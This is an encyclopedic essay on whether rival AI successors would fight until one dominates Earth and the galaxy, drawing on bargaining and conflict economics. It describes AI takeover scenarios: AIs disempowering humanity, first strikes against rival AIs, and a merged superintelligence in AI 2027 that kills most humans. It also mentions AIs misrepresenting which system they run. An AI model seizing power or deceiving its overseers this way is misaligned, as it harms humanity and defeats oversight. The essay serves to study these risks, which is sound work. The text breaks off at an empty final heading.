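# Conflict between AI successors over Earth, and whether its winner would decide the future of the galaxy

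## The claim, where it came from and the terms it uses

Since the late 1990s, economists, philosophers and AI theorists have asked who would control the long-term future if very capable machines shared the Earth with no authority above them. In this scenario, human institutions have lost the real power to AI successors, which are advanced AI systems or groups that such systems run. The successors have different goals but use the same land, energy and factories, and no court or police force can enforce agreements between them.

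One view is that the AI successors would struggle against each other until a single system dominated. If each could destroy the others, the standoff would delay this outcome but not prevent it. The winner would then take the solar system and the stars beyond, and keep them permanently.

### Three claims in one

That story contains three separate claims. The first, one winner, is that rivalry between successors on Earth ends with one of them dominant. The second, no lasting standoff, is that peace through the threat of mutual destruction eventually breaks down. The third, permanent control, is that whoever wins on Earth keeps the galaxy.

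Any of these can be false while the others are true. Successors might divide Earth by an enforceable treaty, so that nobody wins, even though threats alone would not have kept the peace. A standoff might be durable if one formed, but never form because the leader strikes before any rival has a weapon to retaliate with. A system might also control all of Earth but lose the rest of the galaxy to a ship that left before the system won.

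The view requires all three steps, so its probability is found by multiplying the probability of each step given the ones before it. Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that the successors would fight for supremacy instead of reaching a settlement, 60% likely that such a fight would produce a single winner rather than a standoff, and 60% likely that a winner would keep the galaxy. Each step is more likely than not, but the probability of all three is only about 22%. Raising each to 80% gives 51%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. They give the probability of the whole story, not of one power ending up with the galaxy, which could also happen if rivals merged peacefully.

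### The terms

The term for the end state, "singleton", comes from Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine that nobody could thwart. It could arise through conquest, but Bostrom also allowed for one that arose because every advanced culture came to hold the same values. A singleton can be internally diverse, as a liberal state is.

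By this definition, several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other, but a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton while there were independent space colonies within reach. Victory on Earth would therefore not necessarily make the winner a singleton, and anyone who claims that the winner would have permanent control has to explain how it would become one.

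A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several powers exist and none can subdue the rest. Writers disagree about how long it must last. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about rivalry between nations, counts an outcome as multipolar if no nation gains a decisive lead before the end of the 21st century. That period is sensible for foreign policy but very short when the question is who will own a galaxy.

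A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals completely. Some authors want the definition to cover using the lead as well as holding it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of essays on the idea, requires both the ability and the plausible will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A plague that killed 99% of humanity might meet that test for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would not plausibly use it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating rivals may be much harder than destroying them. A successor that can wreck its rival but cannot survive the retaliation is in a mutual destruction standoff and has no decisive advantage.

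The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must commit to overcome a given amount committed to defence. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone, who writes on the governance of space, imagines two stars, each with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit. Stone guesses that a defender would need only about a fifth of the energy an attacker uses. An attacker who commits 100 units of energy then fails against a defender who commits 20, and a defender of equal size has 80 left for everything else. A smaller power with 25 units can stop an attack of 125, but one with 15 can stop only 75, so a rival with 100 will overrun it. These conditions are defence-dominant, and a power can survive alone in them if it has at least a fifth of what its strongest enemy can send.

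If the ratio is reversed, so that each unit of attack overcomes five of defence, either of two equal powers can destroy the other with a fifth of its resources, and a power with 25 units can destroy one with 100. Such conditions are called offence-dominant. They make waiting dangerous and a single winner much easier to imagine. Coalitions, the subject of an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, complicate this calculation because several weak powers may together match a strong one.

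The ratio is rarely constant. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, give the example of computer security. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, and the attacker gets in. If both spend enough to find nearly all the flaws, the defender has patched whatever the attacker discovers. So attack can have the advantage when both sides spend little, and defence when both spend a lot.

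Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also account for time, which a pure cost ratio leaves out. In their simplest model, the leading AI begins to prepare an attack while its rival, which lags behind, has yet to prepare a defence. Only one power remains if preparing the attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus its defence preparations. With an attack time of 6, a lag of 60 and a defence time of 3, in any unit, the leader almost certainly wins. With an attack time of 30, a lag of 15 and a defence time of 3, the rival is ready first and both survive.

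### Origins, 1998 to 2014

The oldest of the main sources, Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), uses economics to model the settlement of a galaxy that nobody wins. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" toward other stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whichever seed lands first. Colonists have different values, but slower lineages fall behind, so the frontier eventually belongs to those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever else they might have wanted. On the frontier, an average of one seed from each star survives to found another colony. The model leaves out differences in how hard a star is to defend, a large omission if the question is who keeps the galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* repeats the worry about such a race but notes that nobody knows how much would be wasted,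 since it is unclear how fast anyone could harvest a star's energy to launch probes.

Bostrom's 2005 essay described Hanson's race as one of the problems that a singleton would solve. He also proposed the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and judged it "more likely true than not". His reasons were the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and the chance that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds with molecular precision) would give one agency a lead it could use to stop others catching up. He thought better surveillance would help a singleton form, while better cryptography might hinder some kinds. Once formed, it "might be perpetually stable" if security technology let it suppress every internal challenge. He therefore made both the claim of one winner and the claim of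 permanent control, with hedges. He wrote little about standoffs, beyond warning that creating a singleton by force, against opponents with significant powers, could be costly and risky.

A decade after his model, Hanson (2008) argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the character of a settled universe depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Late that year he debated AI with the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts that became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed mostly about how fast AI would take off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a lightning-fast one.

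Yudkowsky argued that the number of survivors depends partly on how fast technology advances. On a smooth technological landscape, nobody takes everything, even if competitors keep their discoveries to themselves. On a steeper one, a leader who does not share builds a compounding lead, while sharing keeps competitors close together. A landscape with cliffs is worse, because even after competitors have shared everything, one may make a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs.

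Hanson answered that people can turn any technology into a winner-take-all contest by expecting others to treat it as one, so the claim that AI is special needs a separate argument. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools in order to build better tools and invented the mouse, but did not take over anything. Farming and industry had also spread their gains more evenly than earlier leaps, and Hanson thought this was because information leaked. Yudkowsky saw a world of many powers as a waste, because each would spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence while racing for the stars. Hanson was wary of the total war that making a singleton might require.

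Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" and asked whether a single project could gain one. It also considered whether a project with that advantage would use it. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to seize the world, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's reply that many of the things that hold humans back, such as their attitude to risk, would not hold back an artificial system. Few people would stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it. An agent that values resources in strict proportion to their quantity would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it at slightly better odds.

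The AI researcher Paul Christiano soon raised doubts in the online reading group behind KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. He calculated that a billion-dollar project whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The notes for the following chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, contain an early form of the claim of permanent control. They describe a threshold of ability above which a patient, internally united power with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe, and they put it low enough that human intelligence would already meet it. This claim depends mostly on the condition that the power has no opponents.

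### Who expects one survivor, and who expects many

The bluntest statement that AI systems would fight until one remained comes from A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essayist argues that an AI that wants to stay unchallenged does best to eliminate rivals before they can act, ideally in one strike that reaches every backup. AIs could make agreements, the essayist says, but a single system that prefers to strike first would make them unsafe for everyone, and someone will build such a system. The essayist therefore concludes that "there can only be one winner". Hidden copies might survive, in which case the winner would hunt them while its lead grew. The essayist calls all this speculation.

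More prominent people say something similar about states and companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. The paper illustrates it with statements by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Dario Amodei, head of the laboratory Anthropic. Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, expects the advantage to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", and Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. All three are discussing AI under human direction. Applying the doctrine to AIs that rule themselves requires further argument, since their reasons for fighting or reaching a settlement may differ from a government's.

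Not everyone who expects an unstable period expects one power to emerge from it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* claims that shifting advantages between nations cannot last long, and gives about 17% to one dominant nation, 25% to a multipolar settlement and 58% to humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The 58% leaves open whether one power would emerge because, as a footnote to the post observes, the AIs that took over could be one or many.

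Stone offers the nearest thing to a published estimate for the claim of permanent control. Stone judges that competition on Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future and competition for the Sun's energy settles 30%, with almost nothing left to the race between the stars. Separately, Stone doubts that a weaker power could win its share of the galaxy by threatening mutual destruction, since few would believe that it would destroy itself over distant stars.

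On the other side, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a talk at Stanford in 2007, transcribed by a member of KatjaGrace's reading group, in which he proposed a large ecology of AIs and humans under a common constitution. He argued that humans would probably be too slow to police the machines, but that the machines could police each other, since each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would also prefer many powers, because they think humanity is more likely to find allies among many AIs than to be lucky with one. But they argue provisionally that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defences, which in their model leaves a single power.

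A commenter on *A Brief Chat on World Government* expects AIs to avoid conflict by pooling their resources in a single system that pursues an average of their goals, although each would rather cheat the other if it could. If stars prove much easier to defend than to attack, AIs of different origin might keep whichever ones they reach first. Even if one AI won, distance could undo its victory. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* describes a world government that forbids expansion and rebels who try to slip past it. A reader there remarks that without faster-than-light travel, control of colonies would range from very difficult to impossible. A winner that expanded would then create its own future rivals unless it could first bring about lock-in, an event that leaves far fewer long-run futures possible.

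In December 2026 nobody holds a decisive strategic advantage, and several laboratories are close together at the front of the field. By the reasoning in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, this closeness makes such an advantage less likely. If systems take months or years, not hours, to become far more capable than people, several projects can advance together without any gaining a huge lead. But believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to take over AI research, after which even a small gap would widen at an accelerating rate. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive.

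## Bargaining theory: why AI systems would fight, divide the world or merge

Two AI successors can want the same planet for incompatible purposes and both do better by dividing it than by fighting over it, because a war would destroy some of what they want. Anyone who expects them to fight has to explain what would stop them from making a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) made this question the starting point for explaining wars between states, and most later work on conflict between AIs builds on his answer.

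### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.7, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 to A on average (70 less 10) and 20 to B (30 less 10), so both sides would prefer any split that gives A between 60 and 80. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, and the war costs the two sides fractions c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> of the prize, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the total cost of the war. If the war cost each side 30 instead of 10, both would prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 100.

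Fearon thought the common explanation for war, that no world government stops states from fighting, was incomplete. The lack of a higher authority makes force possible, but it does not explain why two sides would choose a destructive way of reaching a result they could have agreed on in advance. The argument that AI successors would fight because nothing stood above them has the same gap.

The bargaining range exists whenever there is some true chance of each side winning, the prize can be divided, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The risk-indifferent AI that Bostrom had in mind meets the last condition. Its indifference to risk makes it a harder bargainer than a cautious human, but it would still prefer a sure 70 to a war that offers a 70% chance of 100, minus what the war destroys or uses up.

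Fearon also assumed that the winner of a war takes everything, so his argument is relevant to whether AIs would start fighting but is not evidence that fighting would leave only one of them standing.

### Secrets and indivisible prizes

A deal requires some agreement about how a war would go. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.6 chance, A will not take less than 60 and B will not take less than 50, which adds up to more than 100. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so A and B disagree because each knows things the other does not. They could share what they know, but each gains from exaggerating its strength to get better terms, or from hiding it to win if the talks fail.

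Fearon illustrates this with the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. But it could not use that knowledge in negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

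Verbal threats carry little weight for the same reason. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, because Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing. Only an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising an army, can show that a threat is serious, and such actions bring war closer.

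Secrets cannot be the whole explanation, however. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that fighters in long civil wars usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet go on fighting. Similarly, the more British leaders learned about Hitler's aims in 1939 and 1940, the surer they became that they would rather fight him than satisfy him. AIs may be much better than governments at finding out what a rival wants, but if ignorance is not the obstacle to peace, clearer knowledge could bring war sooner.

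Some prizes also seem impossible to share. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and only one agency can be the singleton. Fearon doubted that many real disputes are of this kind, since the parties can add money or other concessions, or take turns. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell showed that a lottery always beats war, even for an indivisible prize. If A and B draw lots, with A holding 70 of 100 tickets, the draw is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, while fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result. Powell concluded that the indivisible prize is really a case of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

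### Promises that will not hold

If B is instead the stronger side for now, with a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, attacking is worth 60 to it. But A is growing faster, and its chance of winning will soon be 0.9. War would then be worth 80 to A and nothing to B, so any later settlement will leave B with between 0 and 20.

A would promise B 65 for ever in return for peace now, since A would keep 35 and a war today is worth only 20 to it. But once A is stronger, nothing will force it to keep the promise. A could give B everything it has while it is still weak, but if the prize is a stream of energy and materials lasting for ages, a year or two of that stream is too little to compensate B. So B attacks now, although both sides know a binding agreement would be better for them.

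Nobody in this example is mistaken or hiding anything, and B need not expect A ever to attack. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later.

Powell worked out how large the change must be to cause war. By fighting today, B could get 60 and A could get 20, which leaves 20 of the prize of 100 as the bargaining surplus. War follows when one side's fighting value is about to rise by more than this surplus, and A's is about to rise by 60, from 20 to 80. If A's chance of winning were going to climb only to 0.45, A's fighting value would rise by 15. As much as 65 would still be available for B, more than the 60 it could get by fighting, and peace could hold.

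How fast power shifts and how much each side would lose in a war therefore matter more than whether a rivalry exists. States usually rise over decades. If a lead in AI research compounds, the balance of power between two AI successors could shift within months by more than their combined losses from a war, and the laggard would have to strike early or accept whatever the leader chose to leave it. The same reasoning is behind proposals that governments should threaten to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI projects. The danger is greatest if the losses from war would also be small. If each side would lose only 1% of the value of what they are fighting over, an expected shift of more than two percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

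The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not build trust between them, because whoever is cheated dies. In the first example, say that A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did. A then needs at least 75 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 35, so no split satisfies both. In general, no division is self-enforcing if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises A's chance of winning by more than the total cost of the war, which is 0.2 here.

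Fearon argues that the effect of offence-dominance depends on the kind of advantage attackers have. If whoever strikes first is more likely to win, the two sides face the gunslingers' problem. If attackers merely lose less in the fighting than defenders do, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war narrows but still exists. And if new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, parties that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

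Some concessions also make the side that receives them more powerful. A mountain pass makes its owner harder to resist, and a chip factory or power station might do the same for an AI successor. Fearon found in later work that if power changes smoothly with each small concession, the sides never fight, because the weaker one keeps making concessions too small to be worth a war. Powell showed that peace can fail if a single concession makes power jump. If the side demanding more also sets the terms, even a small jump can be enough. If its opponent sets them, the jump in the probability of winning must be larger, about 0.25 when a war would destroy a fifth of the prize.

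War can also break out because keeping the peace takes too many resources. In another of Powell's models, each side has to keep spending on arms to deter the other. If the two spend 30% of their combined resources on arms for ever, and a war would destroy 20% of the winner's gains, at least one of them would rather fight once and then disarm. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war. A standoff can therefore end in war even though the deterrent still works. Yudkowsky's complaint that a world of many powers would waste enormous resources on defence is also a reason to doubt that such a world would stay peaceful.

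### What AIs could repair

A rival could in principle read, copy and run an AI's code and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), but governments have nothing comparable to show each other. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton asked how many causes of war such access would remove.

Secrets look like the easiest problem to solve. If every AI could prove its strength, the strongest would do so to get better terms. Any AI that stayed silent would then be known not to be the strongest, so the next strongest would gain by proving its strength too, and so on. This unravelling fails when proof of strength would expose a weakness, as it would have for Japan. Clifton suggests two solutions. Each AI could send a copy of itself to a closed meeting, where the copies inspect each other and report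 back only what the bargain needs. Or one AI could reveal its strength and secret weapons on condition that the other first binds itself not to exploit the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that when AIs can make such conditional disclosures, a peaceful and efficient outcome is always possible.

An AI could make its promises credible by rewriting itself to keep a treaty even when breaking it would benefit it. Rivals could also perform what Clifton calls a value handshake, in which they jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty, and hand power to it. The rising side could not then break the treaty, because it would no longer hold power. Fearon noted a cruder remedy: a rising power can give away some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked, as European states once compensated each other when one of them gained territory. Chips, energy and research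 results may be easier to hand over than a population or an industrial base.

AIs built from the same underlying model may have another way to avoid fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an argument, accepted by some decision theorists, that an AI facing a near copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does, so if it doesn't attack, the copy probably won't either. The argument is much weaker for successors that rival companies trained in different ways.

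All this assumes that AIs develop the tools in time. Clifton thinks that early AIs may be able to start a destructive war well before they can design a trustworthy successor or understand an opponent's inner workings, in which case they would be little better than people at avoiding one. An AI that spent months making itself transparent might also fall behind a rival that spent them building weapons. Some secrets may be impossible to disclose. If a vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight depends on countless details, an opponent may be able to discover it only by running simulations that take a great deal of computing power.

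Hammond and colleagues note that reading another agent's code to establish trust has no practical use yet, and that most results in the area are theoretical. They add that whoever deploys an AI may claim to be running one system while running another. A rival that inspected the claimed system would then learn little about the one controlling the weapons. Hammond and colleagues also do not expect conflict to disappear as agents become more capable, since adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

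The AIs' goals also affect the range of splits that both would accept. If B dislikes each unit A holds half as much as it values a unit of its own, the most it will let A have falls from 80 to about 73. If B cared only about minimizing A's share, its limit would be 60, which is the least A will take, so there would be no range left to bargain over. Clifton considers such pure spite unlikely but explains how milder forms could arise. When developers select AIs for doing better than their opponents, instead of for doing well, an AI gains by harming its rivals even if it does somewhat worse itself.

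### The race to commit first

If two AIs know each other's strength and can make any binding commitment, they could agree to any split in the bargaining range, but they still have to choose one. If A wants an 80% share and B wants A to have 60%, each could use its ability to make binding promises to commit to its own demand instead.

In the first example, suppose A can either be bold and bind itself to a demand for 78, or be cautious and settle for 62. If A is bold and B has not yet bound itself, B will give in, since 22 is better than the 20 it can expect from war. If B has already bound itself to a demand for 38, they go to war and A gets 60. If A is cautious, it gets 62 either way. So boldness gains A 16 if B is still free and loses it 2 if not, and A should be bold whenever it thinks the chance that B is free is more than one in nine. B's calculation is the same. If both are bold, they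 demand a total of 116 out of 100 and fight a war that neither wanted.

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem "commitment races" in 2019. An AI that waits to think may find that its rival has already committed itself, so each is under pressure to decide early, when it understands the situation least. An AI may even do better by not finding out what the other has done, since a demand cannot influence a party that does not know of it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on a similar idea, that an AI could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, an update to the essay reported a possibly fatal flaw and made a smaller claim, that the scheme would keep slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster.

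Hammond and colleagues give a Cold War example of a commitment that people would have found hard to stop. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was believable because so little could interrupt the system, which would also have made a false alarm dangerous. Similarly, a threat delegated to an AI becomes more credible as people become less able to overrule the AI.

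Clifton therefore does not think that a greater ability to make commitments and disclose information can solve this problem, though in principle it can solve the others. A partial improvement could even do harm, by encouraging AIs to make more threats and carry them out. One proposal to limit the damage is for AIs to attach fallback rules to their demands, so that clashing demands lead to another round of bargaining before anyone fights. Another is for an AI to adopt a surrogate goal, which means treating a threat to do something harmless, such as running pointless simulations of clouds, as seriously as a threat to what it really values. An extortionist would then threaten the harmless thing, and little would be lost if the threat were carried out. But an AI has to adopt these measures before it makes its first irrevocable demand.

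If AIs that could make any binding promise did fight, the most likely reason would be that they had made incompatible promises early and in a hurry. For AIs that cannot yet make binding promises, the larger danger is a rapid shift in power.

### Merger

Rivals can end their rivalry without a fight by building a joint successor and handing it control. The best-known fictional example is in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI development. In the darker of its two endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence are in an arms race in 2029. Their governments reach a peace agreement with the help of AI advisers, but the real bargain is between the two AIs. They agree to create a new system, Consensus-1, that inherits goals from both. It later kills almost all humans with a biological weapon, and robots go on to settle the solar system. The story isn't evidence, but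 it illustrates that an agreement between successors need not protect anyone outside it.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another AI Futures Project scenario, begins with a closer race, in which two American companies trail the leader by a month. A reader's comment on the scenario describes a settlement in which a system again called Consensus-1 rules the Earth and enforces a treaty that limits one AI, Agent-4, to 25% of the resources of space and another, Deep-2, to 50%. The rest goes to humans through markets and property rights, and a robotic police force deals with violations.

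Such a merger produces one winner in the sense that only one independent power remains on Earth, as after a conquest, and Consensus-1 is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But none of the original AIs has dominated the others, and the aims of at least two survive. A merger therefore contradicts the claim that successors would struggle until one of them won, but not the claim that the winner's control would be permanent. It may even strengthen the second claim, because the merged AI would begin with all the original AIs' resources, no enemies on Earth and no losses from a war.

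A merger contract has to fix each side's share of the resources, or count each further unit for less than the one before. Suppose A wants as much as possible of one thing and B as much as possible of another, both goals require the same energy, and the merged system simply adds up the goals with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each unit of energy scores 0.7 when it goes to A's goal and 0.3 when it goes to B's, so the system gives everything to A, and B would never agree to that. Maximising 0.7 times the logarithm of A's share plus 0.3 times the logarithm of B's instead gives A exactly 70% and B 30%. Under such terms, a joint system could improve on a plain partition when A and B have different preferences. If A is impatient and B is not, A could take more of the energy available now in return for a smaller part of the distant stars.

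The shares depend on each party's strength at the time of signing, because each compares the offer with what it could get by fighting. If A and B divide the bargaining surplus equally and war would do them equal damage, A's share equals its chance of winning, so a 0.7 chance gives A 70 out of 100 and an even chance gives it 50. The shares also depend on how much damage war would do to each side. If A still has a 0.7 chance of winning but war would do it 20 in damage and B none, both would accept any share for A from 50 to 70, and an equal division of the surplus gives A only 60.

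The date of the settlement therefore matters a great deal. In the example of the rising power, B could insist on at least 60 today, and a joint successor could make that share permanent, even though A would soon have been much stronger. If building the successor took longer than A's rise, and B could not attack in the meantime, B would get at most 20. AIs with the same goals and long-run prospects could thus divide the galaxy very differently depending on which was ahead in one particular month. They would also have good reason to spend heavily on arms before the talks, since each extra point in their chance of winning would permanently add about a point to their share.

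If control passes to the new system in one step, a side that has hidden a copy of itself or a flaw in that system could seize everything. This kind of jump in power leads to war in Powell's models. Fearon's result about small concessions suggests passing control gradually, with each side checking the other at every stage.

A third AI complicates matters further because it may have reason to attack two others that agree to merge. Suppose three equally strong AIs each have a one in three chance of winning a general war, and having twice the strength makes a power's odds four times as good. Once two of them have merged, the third's chance of winning falls to one in five. It would do better to attack before the other two finish building their successor, unless it would lose more from the war than from the merger or the others let it join.

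## Models of contests and growth: when one rival outruns the rest

The example of two merging AIs and a suspicious third assumed that doubling a power's strength quadruples its odds of winning. If doubling its strength only doubled its odds, the third AI would have one chance in three both before and after the merger, so the merger would give it no reason to attack. Economists who study conflict use the term "decisiveness" for how sharply the odds of winning rise with strength. Decisiveness and the speed at which rivals grow largely determine whether a small lead fades or turns into control of everything.

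### How a small lead grows

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out when rivals with no ruler above them can keep coexisting. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995), each contender divides its effort between using the resources it holds and fighting to defend them or take more. Such anarchy need not be chaotic. Examples in the later book version (Hirshleifer 2009) include gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and elephant seals fighting over females.

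If two contenders make fighting efforts F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> and end up with shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the usual formula is

p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>2</sub> = (F<sub>1</sub>/F<sub>2</sub>)<sup>m</sup>

where m is decisiveness. A contender that makes twice its rival's effort gets twice its rival's share when m is 1, four times when m is 2 and only 1.4 times when m is 0.5. The p's can also stand for chances of winning everything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, describe a result by Jia that gives m a physical meaning. If luck multiplies each side's strength by a random factor, a higher m corresponds to less luck.

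Suppose both sides always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and whatever they win becomes their resources for the next round. Each round then raises the ratio between them to the power m. A side that starts 10% ahead has the following lead over its rival:

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
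| 2 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 21.1 |

When m is 2, the leader has about 95% of everything after five rounds and 99.8% after six. When m is 1.2, it needs nineteen rounds to reach 95%, which might leave time for something else to intervene. When m is below 1, the lead disappears.

Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m) and every contender's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In the simplified version above, the dividing line for m is 1.

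Nobody has measured m for a war between AI successors. It might be high if they know the battlefield well and make few mistakes, because luck would then matter less. But if they scatter copies of themselves over thousands of sites, they would be hard to destroy in any one battle, which suggests a low m.

If anarchy breaks down, the result could be a single ruler or what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", a condition in which nobody holds territory. Fish in the open sea live this way, eating whatever they find and moving on. Hanson's colonists, who take any star they reach first, are closer to amorphy than to conquest.

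### Why the weaker side may fight harder

The table assumes that both sides put the same fraction of their wealth into fighting. Hirshleifer thought this unlikely. In a passage reproduced on UCLA's memorial page, *Jack Hirshleifer*, he wrote that the poorer side generally has more reason to invest in fighting, so conflict can make incomes more equal.

A simple model illustrates why. Two successors have 110 and 90 units of resources. Each spends some on arms and uses the rest to produce, and then they divide their combined output in proportion to their arms (so m is 1). Another unit of arms reduces joint output by one unit and brings the same gain in share whichever side adds it, so both stop arming at 50 units. The richer side produces 60 and the poorer 40, and each takes half of the 100, so the richer side gains nothing from its lead.

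When one side has 160 units and the other has 40, the poorer side spends all 40 on arms. The richer side's best reply is to spend about 49, which gives it only 55% of the output. When m is 2, the two sides split the output equally as long as the richer has no more than twice the resources of the poorer. In this model, the 10% lead that grew to 21-fold in the table disappears at once.

This equality assumes that the richer side cannot protect its own production and that each side cares only about its income in the current round. Both assumptions may fail for AI successors. A government has citizens who want to consume, so it has reasons not to put everything into arms. An AI whose goals lie far in the future has fewer such reasons. It might accept a low income for a century to be stronger at the end, and a rich successor willing to do this would arm in proportion to its wealth.

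Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that caring about the future can also cause war where short-sighted rivals would settle, because victory changes the winner's position in every later round. Powell described how peace can fail because keeping it takes too much spending on arms, and the model above shows how large this effect can be. Two successors with 100 units each spend 50 on arms every round and receive 50. If they fight once, the winner produces 200 in every later round. An even chance of that is worth 100 per round, twice what each receives in peace, so fighting leaves each side better off on average within two rounds, even if the war destroys half of one round's output.

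The model also connects Hirshleifer's two conditions. Two equal successors with 100 units each receive 50 when m is 1, 33 when m is 2 and 25 when m is 3, because both spend more on arms when decisiveness is higher. If each needs 40 units to maintain its machines, they cannot both survive at m = 2, even though neither has beaten the other. Adding rivals has a similar effect. When m is 1, five successors with 100 units each would receive 20 apiece. If each needed 30, at most three could survive.

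These costs are also a reason to stop fighting. *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order* (Dowd 1997), a published reply to Hirshleifer, agrees that violent orders are fragile but argues that they can also break down into peaceful orders without a ruler. Medieval merchants judged disputes in their own courts and enforced the verdicts by refusing to trade with anyone who ignored them. Dowd quotes the case of a dealer who sold partly putrid herring and made good the loss because he could not otherwise stay in business. Parties can also deposit a bond in advance and lose it if they disobey the arbitrator.

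Merchants obeyed because they depended on one another. A successor with its own mines, power stations and chip factories would lose much less from exclusion from trade. If trade brings it 10 units a year and breaking an agreement brings 30 at once, the threat of exclusion deters it only if it expects more than three more years of trade. Even heavy dependence might not be enough, since Hirshleifer found that making rivals' production more complementary does not systematically favour peace. Dowd's examples also involve many small parties, none of which could have defeated all the others.

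### Attack, defence and the scale of spending

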